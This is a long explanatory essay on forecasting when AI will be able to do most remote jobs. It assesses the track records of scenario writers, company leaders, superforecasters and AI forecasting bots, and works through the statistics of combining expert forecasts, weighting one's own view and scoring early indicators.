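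The revenue prediction held up better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI also sped up programming less than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think they overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, which explains most of that gap. Overall, they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%.

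They graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They thought the lower figures more informative and used them for the headline, which counts in their favour.

The scenario goes from April 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months. At 65% of that pace, the same events take 51 months and end in mid-2029. At 75%, they take 44 months and end around December 2028, which is Ruth's deadline. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly later, so they added about a year to the mid-2029 date. But the calculation also assumes that the untested part of the scenario, in which AI takes over its own development, will be off by the same factor as the part people could measure, and the grades don't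 support that assumption.

### Company leaders

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted within six months took six to eighteen. Todd had already argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the comparison supports a position he held beforehand. But he also reports that two of his own five formal forecasts missed, with outcomes outside his intervals, because he had predicted much slower progress.

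The leaders look much worse under a different scoring method. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades famous public predictions as hits or misses. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were Anthropic's Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

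These two assessments are compatible, because a prediction that comes true nine months late counts as a miss in the ledger but a near success by Todd's rule. The ledger also covers only five predictions, chosen from the loudest, which are probably less careful than average. Vague wording makes predictions harder to score, too. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated their own prediction that AIs would function "more like employees" in 2025 as fairly accurate, while Altman's similar claim is listed as wrong in the ledger.

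Ruth can sensibly treat a leader's date as the early end of her range. If a leader says two years, she can take Todd's rule as a reason to consider two to six. But the rule is based on predictions about the next few months, so applying it to years is a big stretch. It may fail altogether for claims like Musk's, where there is no agreed way to tell whether the event has happened.

### Forecasts that were too fast

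Forecasters have also overestimated AI, usually on questions about its effects on society. The AI Digest's respondents thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and output by now. Todd was among them, even though he thought AI might soon be able to do most work.

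An older analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found a similar mixture in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. These results don't support the view that forecasters are simply too cautious about AI.

Forecasters may make the opposite error about technology in general. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) discusses a study of about a million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Overall, events that these platforms gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. But *Research from Tel Aviv University* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports that the platforms gave technological events too high a probability on average. Many of these questions are probably about whether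 a company will launch something by a certain date, and launches are often late. A forecaster can be too optimistic about launch dates and still underestimate how well the product will score.

Ruth's claim falls somewhere between these types. It could be true even if nobody adopted the AI or put it on sale, so the good record of forecasts of slow economic change is only weak evidence against it. But her claim is about doing whole jobs, and the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI comes mostly from tests with checkable answers.

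### AI systems as forecasters

Ruth could also ask an AI. Specialised forecasting systems combine a language model with software that helps it research and answer questions, and they have improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap about 94% of the time. The best people still have some advantage, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

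De Neufville (2026) gives a similar account in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, and the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI was statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. He works with a company that makes such systems, but he was publicly reversing his earlier opinion.

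The ForecastBench result is less impressive than it sounds. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters complain that the human scores come from one exercise in 2024 and that many questions suit AI because they rely on plentiful data. Good Judgment has an interest in defending human forecasters, but anyone can check those facts. *The copier line* adds that half the questions come from forecasting sites and that forecasters see the site's probability when they answer, so a system could do well on those questions by copying it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which reviews Metaculus's results and about 80 other sources, places bots above the public and below the best human forecasters. Wilson's summer results suggest that the gap between bots and the best humans is now small.

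Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If AI forecasters learn how fast to expect progress from what people have written, their agreement with human forecasters adds little evidence.

Alexander also reports that about a year ago AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. The researchers he spoke to think the systems have improved but still trail top superforecasters. Ruth split her claim into conditional questions of this kind. She can reasonably ask a bot about METR's next measurement, but bots have no comparable record on questions like how likely TED-AI is if a superhuman AI researcher comes first.

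### A bias, or the same surprise several times?

Some experts told Alexander that there is no real problem with AI forecasts. Even an unbiased forecaster is sometimes surprised, and one breakthrough can make many forecasts wrong at once. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for such a breakthrough, since they raised scores in maths and programming together. Someone who failed to foresee them would have underestimated FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Olympiad result for the same reason.

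If the forecasters have a lasting bias, Ruth should move their dates earlier. If they have had bad luck, she should mostly keep their dates but widen the intervals.

Counting each question separately makes the case for bias look stronger than it is. Ten unbiased, independent forecasts would all be too low only about once in a thousand times, but ten forecasts that depend on the same breakthrough could all be too low half the time, so it is better to count years. Piper and her co-writers found that progress in language models surprised machine-learning researchers and superforecasters in both 2022 and 2023. If Alexander is right that forecasters were too low in every year up to 2026, they were too low five years in a row, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But this still assumes that the years are independent, and the AI Digest's respondents were not consistently too low in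 2025.

Earlier evidence is mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, their forecasts looked about right on the broadest summary, although a second survey made that conclusion less clear.

The best argument for a real bias is that forecasters repeated the error after they had seen it. The XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022, so a breakthrough can excuse their error. That excuse is weaker for LEAP's panellists, who already knew about reasoning models when they forecast LiveCodeBench Pro in late 2025. Their median time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 nearly came true within weeks of the survey opening. The bias also has plausible causes. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests that people who practise on short-term questions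 learn that things change more slowly than they expect, and that this lesson may mislead them about longer periods. The two mistakes Todd describes, compromising between trends and misreading small gains, would also push forecasts down.

So there is probably a bias, at least in forecasts of benchmark scores by superforecasters and general panels. Its size is hard to apply to other forecasts. AI was about five years early in reaching the LiveCodeBench Pro score that the median expert predicted for 2030, but subtracting five years from a forecast of 2050, or dividing the remaining time by some factor, would be little better than guessing.

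### Access, money and caution

Company staff have seen results that Ruth hasn't. How much this should count depends on the date in the forecast. Suppose a company's unreleased model is four months ahead of anything public. At METR's current rate, that lead is roughly one doubling of the time horizon, which gives the staff a great advantage in forecasting the next few months. But at that rate the time horizon would double about seven times by the end of 2028, and for the other six doublings the staff are extending a trend just as Ruth is. They may also know how much computing power the company has ordered, which helps with longer forecasts.

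Access is most useful when an insider can say what kind of thing he has seen. If he says "We have a model that does this task," events will soon confirm or refute him, but Ruth can't check "If you had seen what I've seen, you would agree." Even METR's staff, with unusual access to Anthropic, couldn't agree on what the evidence meant. Ruth can test insiders as a group by looking at questions on which secret results should have helped. If they don't beat well-informed outsiders on those questions, she has no reason to defer to their access on harder ones.

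A speaker's financial interest affects how much weight a statement deserves. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's earlier article, argued that company leaders' incentives are so strong that their statements are weak evidence. Bayes' rule can quantify this. Suppose a leader who is raising money would predict AGI within two years 90% of the time if his company's evidence pointed that way, and 70% of the time if it didn't. His prediction is then only 1.3 times as likely in the first case, so it should raise a 30% probability that the evidence points that way to about 36%. If he had nothing to gain and would make the prediction only 20% of the time without such evidence, it should raise the probability from 30% to about 66%.

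A prediction can be true even if the speaker profits from it. The leaders' statements gave Ruth little reason to expect fast progress, but fast progress came anyway. A leader who tells investors that progress has slowed deserves more attention than usual, because he is speaking against his own interest and would seldom do so without evidence. People outside the companies have interests too. Forecasting firms benefit if people think forecasting works, and a writer whose readers expect alarm or reassurance may lose them by changing his mind.

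Professional caution is harder to measure. A researcher who predicts a breakthrough that doesn't come may look foolish to colleagues, whereas few people remember who failed to predict one that did. Superforecasters earned their reputation partly on questions where the usual answer was that little would happen. But caution can't fully explain their errors about AI, since the XPT's superforecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. A large gap between what people say in public and the probabilities the same people give in anonymous surveys would suggest that they are protecting their reputations.

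Guesses about motives can also be wrong. Some of the AI Digest's respondents forecast low Cybench scores because they thought companies wouldn't want to publish evidence that their models were good at hacking, but the companies published high scores. If a group has a record, it is safer to correct for the errors in that record than for the errors its incentives might cause.

### Auditing one confident person

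Much of the case for bold forecasts rests on a few individuals, whose supporters remember the successes. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. That is impressive, but if a thousand commentators each make a bold prediction with a 2% chance of coming true, about twenty will be right. Ruth would need to see Schmidt's other predictions before giving him much credit for this one.

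*2025 in AI predictions* is a fuller list, with dated predictions from many people and grades for the failures as well as the successes. One person expected language models to keep failing at a word puzzle and later admitted underestimating them. Another expected models as good as o3 to run on fairly modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025, which happened a quarter late. Both predictions count as wrong, but the errors are in opposite directions and differ greatly in size.

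In a well-known 2022 forum post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that many people concerned about AI gave too much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky's very high estimate of the risk. He examined Yudkowsky's earlier statements about dramatic new technology rather than the arguments for the estimate. Around 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably to cause human extinction. A couple of years later, he thought his own small team might build a transformative AI by about 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected one project to pull far ahead of all others quite suddenly, without needing enormous computing power.

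Garfinkel chose forecasts that resembled the one in dispute. Each was a confident prediction of sudden and extreme change that Yudkowsky had reached largely by abstract argument. Readers would have learned much less from a record of predicting elections. Garfinkel also separated the clear failures from those people could reasonably dispute, such as the 2008 debate, and acknowledged that Yudkowsky had worried about AI long before most experts did.

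The audit had weaknesses. Garfinkel concentrated on failures, because he thought the successes were already familiar, so his list can't show how often Yudkowsky is right. It also included early predictions that Yudkowsky made when he was about 20 and had long since disowned. Yudkowsky has argued that AI's development has matched Hanson's picture even less than his own, which is a relevant reply to anyone who would defer to Hanson instead.

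A complete audit would include the successes and weigh them by the probabilities given at the time. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave about 8%. AI did win gold by then, and people often cite this as a victory for Yudkowsky. The result favours his forecast over Christiano's by about two to one, though both men had thought it unlikely.

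Ruth audits Kokotajlo, whose method is closest to hers. She starts with *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 scenario. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, while its predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. Next she adds *AI 2027*, with progress at 65–75% of the predicted pace, and the time-horizon curve that overshot. In early 2026 his median date for fully automated coding was 2029, later than the 2027 date in *AI 2027*, and by August he had moved it earlier, to May 2028. She writes down all three dates, because someone looking for hits could later pick whichever turned out best.

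On this record, Kokotajlo is one of the better guides to how fast AI's technical abilities will grow, though progress was somewhat slower than in his most dramatic scenario. Ruth would give his forecast of automated coding more weight than the panel's. The record is much less informative about whether an AI that excels at research will soon be able to do most remote jobs, because none of the forecasts she can grade was about that step.

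## Combining your estimate with the experts'

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that 300 experts have answered Ruth's exact question about the end of 2028, and that their average is 20%. (LEAP's panel would probably give less.) To combine their forecasts with her own 60%, Ruth has to choose a way of averaging and a weight for her own view, and the weight will usually matter more.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

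With equal weights, the simple average of 60% and 20% is 40%. The other common method averages the log-odds and converts the result back. The log-odds of 60% and 20% are 0.41 and −1.39, which average −0.49, or 38%. The two results are close here, but they differ much more when one estimate is near 0% or 100%. If the experts had said 1%, the simple average would be 30.5% and the log-odds average 11%.

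Averaging log-odds is more sensitive to extreme forecasts than averaging probabilities. A simple average of probabilities hardly changes if an expert says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, although getting there from even odds takes about twice as much evidence. Averaging log-odds also gives the same answer whether forecasters combine their forecasts before or after updating on shared news. Suppose a result is three times as likely if Ruth's claim is true as if it is false. Each forecaster adds 1.10 to her log-odds, so the average rises by 1.10 too. With simple averaging, combining first and then updating gives 67%, while updating first gives 62%.

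The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the simple average. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 1%, and you think one of them has taken everything into account and the other has nothing to add, but you can't tell which. The right answer is then 5.5%, not the 3.2% you get from averaging log-odds. The post also shows that log-odds averages may not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts forecast three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log-odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Ruth would have the same problem if she averaged the log-odds for each year separately.

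Two examples from the comments on that post show that the better way to average forecasts depends on who the forecasters are. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The simple average is about 1%, which is far too high for a lottery, while the log-odds average is about one in 20 million. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence in the next year. Nine people look at the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The numbers are the same, but this time the simple average is much closer to the truth.

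On ordinary forecasting questions, combining forecasts as log-odds seems to work somewhat better than averaging the probabilities. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) found that a formula based on log-odds beat simple averaging on forecasts from over 1,300 experts. One of the post's commenters reports a similar pattern on Metaculus. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* reports that the simple average beat the geometric mean, but it used the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is a different formula from averaging log-odds.

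Averaging log-odds is a reasonable default when the forecasters are all competent and each may know something the others don't. Averaging the probabilities directly is better when one forecaster is probably right and you can't tell which, or when an extreme forecast may be careless.

### Extremizing

Sometimes the best combined forecast is more extreme than any of the individual forecasts. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give a simple example. A basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Somebody picks one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Both correctly give a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. The combined forecast should also be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips, because the second flip is additional evidence. Someone who hears only the two forecasts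 can't tell which combined forecast is right.

Extremizing means moving an average further from some starting point, usually 50%, to allow for evidence that the forecasters hold separately. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73%.

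One of their two reasons is random error near the ends of the scale. If the best available forecast is 99%, an error can raise a forecaster's number by only one point but can lower it by many, so the average will tend to be too low. Taking the median, or averaging log-odds, mostly avoids this. The other reason is that sensible forecasters hold back because they know they may be missing something. If everyone says 60% based on different information, a person who had all of it could be much more confident. But Baron and his co-writers also found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were too extreme to begin with.

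The starting point can be a base rate other than 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, measure extremeness from the base rate that everyone knew beforehand. It rains in Phoenix on about one day in ten, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. The same pair of forecasts can therefore need adjusting in opposite directions, depending on the starting point. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. If they started from 50%, each found three-to-one evidence against the claim, and their combined evidence justifies 10%. If they started from 10%, each found three-to-one evidence for the claim, and their combined evidence justifies 50%.

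This is a serious problem for Ruth, because nobody knows the base rate for an AI that can do nearly every remote job. If she extremizes the experts' 20% by a factor of 1.5, she gets 11% when she starts from 50%, but 35% when she starts from 5%.

Extremizing is also less justified when forecasters rely on the same information. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for the factor that gives the best guaranteed performance when each extra expert adds less than the one before. With many experts it approaches √3, about 1.73, but if the experts' information is completely shared, the right factor is 1, which means no extremizing. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) similarly recommends very little extremizing for people who work closely together and a lot for people with widely different sources. Lichtendahl and his colleagues show that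 shared information can even justify moving the average back towards the base rate.

AI experts read the same papers, see the same benchmark scores and mostly know METR's chart. Because they share so much information, and because the base rate is unknown, Ruth is better off not adjusting the average.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Experts who share information also share mistakes, and this limits how much a large panel can improve on a small one. Suppose each of n experts has an error with variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

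(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

If the errors were independent, an average of m experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 300 experts and r = 0.3, m is about 3.3. Adding more experts cannot raise m above 1/r, which is 3.33 here. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) proves a similar result, that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

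An r of 0.3 may be too low. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) estimated this correlation among professional economists who had forecast the US economy since 1968, and found 0.80–0.84 for growth and 0.58–0.65 for inflation. At those values, even an unlimited number of economists would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and 1.5–1.7 on inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts cut the mean squared error by only 13–16%, and averaging fifteen cut it by 15–19%. Diebold, Mora and Shin also prove that the formula still holds when some experts are better than others or some are more alike than others, as long as one uses the average variance and the average covariance.

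Nobody has measured r for AGI forecasts, since none has resolved. It could be lower than for economic growth, because AI experts disagree so widely, but they may still share a large error. If a new training method appears that no one foresaw, forecasts of 2035 and 2070 will both turn out to be too late.

Averaging forecasts can make the information they share look more reliable than it is. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (2022) points out that a simple average gives too much weight to what the judges all know and too little to what each knows separately. If 300 forecasters have read the same article, its argument influences the average through all 300 of their estimates.

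de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, consider someone who understands each source separately but knows nothing about how the sources are correlated. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed result is to use one source and ignore the rest. Ruth needn't be that pessimistic, because she knows something about who reads whom.

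### The weight on one's own view

Suppose Ruth is as accurate as a typical expert and her errors are independent of the panel's. Her error has variance σ² and the panel's average has variance σ²/m. If she gives herself a weight w and the panel 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²σ²/m,

which is smallest when w = 1/(1 + m). With m = 3.3, her weight is 0.23. The combined forecast is then 27% if she averages log-odds and 29% if she averages probabilities.

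This is far more than one vote in 301, and it comes entirely from her independence. Suppose her errors are correlated with each expert's at 0.3, just as theirs are with one another's. Then nothing distinguishes her from the panel's other members, and her weight is 1/301. In general, if her error variance is A, the panel's is B and the covariance between them is C, the best weight is

w = (B − C) / (A + B − 2C).

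The table varies one assumption at a time. "Accuracy" compares Ruth's error variance with that of a single expert.

| Correlation among experts | Ruth's correlation with each expert | Ruth's accuracy | Her weight | Log-odds average | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | Equal | 0.23 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0 | Equal | 0.09 | 23% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0 | Equal | 0.38 | 33% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Equal | 0.11 | 23% | 25% |
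| 0.3 | 0.3 | Equal | 0.003 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0 | Half the variance | 0.38 | 33% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0 | Twice the variance | 0.13 | 24% | 25% |

The method of averaging changes the answer by at most about two points, while the assumptions change it by up to 15. For Ruth to deserve half the weight with r = 0.3, her typical error would have to be about 55% of a single expert's. That is possible for METR's next measurement, which she has studied closely, but hard to believe for the future of remote work.

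The equal weight view gives Ruth a weight of 1/301 only if the experts' errors are completely independent or she shares those errors as much as the experts share them with each other. So she can accept that every panellist is her peer and still keep nearly a quarter of the weight, but she has to judge honestly how independent her errors are. Reading different articles isn't enough if they all repeat the same argument. Her errors are probably weakly correlated with those of an economist who has never looked at the trend, and strongly correlated with those of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who start from the same chart. If the panel already includes many people like them, her estimate adds less than the first row of the table suggests.

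### Correcting a biased panel

So far we have assumed that the errors average zero. If the experts' forecasts are consistently too low, as the record suggests for AI benchmarks, Ruth should correct their number before she considers giving her own more weight.

Suppose the experts' past forecasts of similar events were too low by 0.8 in log-odds. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds of their 20% gives 36%. Ruth combines this with her own 60%, still giving herself a weight of 0.23, and gets 41%. Raising her own weight to 0.57 without correcting their forecast would give the same figure, so the two approaches may look equivalent.

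The two methods give different results for Pavel, whose own forecast is 10%. If he corrects the experts' forecast to 36% and gives his own a weight of 0.23, he gets 28%. If he leaves theirs at 20% and raises his own weight to 0.57, he gets 14%, so he has responded to evidence that the experts are too low by lowering his forecast. Giving your own forecast more weight corrects the experts' bias only if your forecast happens to differ from theirs in the direction of the correction.

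Correcting the experts' bias can also be a reason to trust them more, because a group that is always wrong by about the same amount is very useful once you know the amount. Suppose their errors vary around the constant 0.8 with a standard deviation of only 0.5. Their mean squared error is 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89 before the correction and 0.25 after it. If Ruth's own errors are independent of theirs, average zero and have a mean square of 0.5, the best weight on her own estimate falls from 0.64 to 0.33.

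Ruth doesn't know whether the experts' bias extends to claims about whole jobs, because the evidence for it comes mostly from benchmarks. If she thinks there is an even chance that the bias of 0.8 applies to her claim, she should average the two probabilities, 20% without the correction and 36% with it, because one of them is right and she can't tell which. The average is 28%, and combining it with her own estimate gives 35%. She should also check whether she has the same bias. If she predicted slower benchmark progress than occurred, her own estimate needs correcting too.

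### What people do with advice

In experiments, people tend to give others' opinions too little weight. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) reviews studies in which people estimate a quantity, see somebody else's estimate and then can revise their own. They typically move about 30% of the way towards the other estimate, although moving halfway would be right if both people were equally good judges. If Ruth did this, she would go from 60% to 48%. With a weight of 0.23 on her own estimate, she would instead move 77% of the way, because the panel's estimate deserves more weight than one person's.

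The 30% figure is an average, so it doesn't show how often people choose one estimate outright. In one representative study, they kept their own estimate 36% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10% of the time, and ended up near the middle only 17.5% of the time.

Part of the reason is that people misunderstand averaging. Mannes and his colleagues asked 96 adults about a committee of five that forecasts attendance at films. The best member is wrong by 10 people on average, and the others by 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 of the adults answered 30, the error of the average member. That would be right only if all five always erred in the same direction. If one member is 10 too high and another is 20 too low, their average is 5 too low.

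Averaging two forecasts helps even for a yes-or-no event, where the outcome is 0 or 1 and the forecasts can't fall on opposite sides of it. For any two forecasts a and b, the Brier score of their average is lower (better) than the average of their Brier scores by (a − b)²/4, which is 0.04 for forecasts of 60% and 20%. If the event happens, those forecasts score 0.16 and 0.64, which average 0.40, while a forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.20, while the 40% forecast scores 0.16. Someone who can't tell which forecaster is better can therefore expect a better score from averaging than from picking one at random, whether or not the event happens.

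One good half-year can be very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, though people usually think they can tell which forecasters are best. The *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of roughly 50 economists for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, he ranked 34th for his growth forecasts and 32nd for inflation.

### Small crowds and test questions

A compromise is to choose several good forecasters and average their forecasts. Mannes and his colleagues tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by economists, ranking the judges by past accuracy and averaging the top few. Groups of three to six almost always beat the single judge with the best record and regularly beat the average of the whole crowd. A small group leaves out the weakest judges, still lets the others' errors partly cancel, and doesn't depend on identifying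 the best person. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), which compares prediction markets with polls of forecasters, also recommends small groups of people with proven ability.

This fits what Diebold, Mora and Shin found about economists: averaging five to ten forecasters provided nearly all the benefit of averaging. Ruth can therefore follow a handful of people closely instead of collecting hundreds of forecasts, but she should choose people who reason in different ways. She should also write down her list before looking up their AGI forecasts, because otherwise she is likely to favor people who agree with her.

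Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, choose judges in a way that partly accounts for shared mistakes. They measure how much each judge contributes to the group's performance and build the combined forecast from those who improve it. By this measure, a moderately accurate judge whose mistakes are unusual can contribute more than a very accurate one who duplicates somebody else.

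Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed the best-known method of weighting experts by performance. Each expert answers the questions of interest along with some test questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will be below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest.

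Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For example, if an expert answers ten test questions and one true answer falls below her 90% range, four fall within the range but below her median, and five fall within it but above her median, her score is about 0.68. If a second expert has two true answers below his range, two above it and three on each side of his median within it, his range has missed four times out of ten and his score is about 0.10. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. If the two experts are equally informative, the first gets nearly seven times the weight of the second. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined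 forecast performs best on the test questions.

Ruth could do this with METR's next measurements, benchmark scores and the AI companies' revenue, and answer the questions herself too. The weights would then depend on performance instead of reputation, and she would probably find that her own intervals are too narrow. But none of these questions would test the step from AI research to other jobs, and with only a few questions, the weights would depend largely on luck. Diebold and his coauthors note that simple averages do surprisingly well against more complex combinations. If the test questions are few or only loosely related to the claim, it is therefore safer to give equal weight to a few well-chosen forecasters.

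### When the experts form two camps

The formula for the effective number of experts assumes a single panel in which any two members' errors are about equally correlated. AGI forecasters look more like two camps, one expecting AGI within a few years and the other within a few decades. Suppose 290 of Ruth's experts belong to the slow camp and 10 to the fast one. If errors within each camp have a correlation of 0.8, like the economists' errors about growth, the slow camp counts as 1.25 independent experts and the fast camp as 1.22. The slow camp is 29 times as large, but the two camps deserve almost the same weight if their members are equally good and the camps' errors are independent of each other.

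Averaging your date with the experts' would be a mistake. The table shows two invented camps. The slow camp roughly follows the overall probabilities implied by LEAP's figures, and the last column weights the two camps equally.

| TED-AI arrives | Fast camp | Slow camp | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 50% | 4% | 27% |
| 2029–2034 | 30% | 8% | 19% |
| 2035–2050 | 10% | 28% | 19% |
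| 2051–2065 | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| After 2065 or never | 6% | 40% | 23% |

The fast camp's median is the end of 2028 and the slow camp's is around 2057, so the midpoint is 2043. A forecaster who said "2043, give or take seven or eight years" would put most of her probability on a period to which the fast camp gives 10% and the slow camp 28%, so both camps would think she was probably wrong. Someone who can't tell which camp is right should believe the mixture, which keeps substantial chances of a very early date and of a very late one. If Ruth quoted only the mixture's median, about 2038, it would be just as misleading.

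Averaging the two camps' probabilities suits this case because the uncertainty is mainly about which camp has the right picture. An alternative, the equivalent of averaging log-odds, is to take the geometric mean of their probabilities for each period and rescale the results to total 100%. This method favours dates that neither camp rules out. It makes 2035–2050 the most likely period, at 24%, and lowers the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 from 27% to 20%.

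Ruth mostly shares the fast camp's view and relies on its data and much of its reasoning, so she shouldn't count her own 60% estimate as a third independent opinion. She can instead use what she knows to decide how much weight to give each camp. She gives the fast camp a weight of 60% because people who extend trends have predicted benchmark results better. She goes no higher because that record is weak evidence about the step from AI research to other jobs. These weights give her a 32% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028.

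She can revise the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose 2028 ends without TED-AI, an outcome the fast camp gave a 50% chance and the slow camp 96%. The fast camp's weight then falls from 60% to 44%. It loses much less credibility than people will probably say at the time, because it had given this outcome even odds.

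## Assessing predictions that cannot be checked in time

Ruth's forecast is now 32%, and nobody will know until the end of 2028 whether TED-AI arrived in time. Even then, one outcome will be weak evidence about a 32% forecast, because neither result would be very surprising. In the meantime, she can look for earlier events that would change the forecast, compare forecasts with one another, or test her method on years whose results she already knows.

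### Scoring an early indicator

An early indicator is a question that will resolve soon and whose answer would change the long-term forecast. To score one, Ruth needs to estimate the probability that the answer is yes, and what her long-term forecast would be after a yes and after a no. For these estimates to be consistent, her current forecast must equal the average of the two later forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer.

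Suppose she asks whether, by the end of 2027, clients who don't know who did the work will rate AI's handling of month-long legal cases as highly as that of experienced lawyers. She gives this a 40% chance. If it happens, she will raise her forecast to 56%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 16%. The weighted average is 0.4 × 56% + 0.6 × 16% = 32%, which equals her current forecast, as it should.

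At 32%, she expects a Brier score of 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.218. Once she knows the answer about legal work, she can expect

0.4 × (0.56 × 0.44) + 0.6 × (0.16 × 0.84) = 0.179,

so the question would remove about 18% of her uncertainty. The table compares it with two others.

| By the end of 2027 | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches experienced lawyers on month-long cases | 40% | 56% | 16% | 18% |
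| A large company hands 95% of its remote jobs to AI | 2% | 90% | 31% | 3% |
| METR's 50% horizon passes 400 hours | 80% | 36% | 16% | 3% |

A company handing over its remote jobs to AI would change the forecaster's mind most, but she is almost sure it won't happen in time. She has spent two years watching METR's chart, but she already expects the time horizon to pass 400 hours, so seeing it happen would tell her little.

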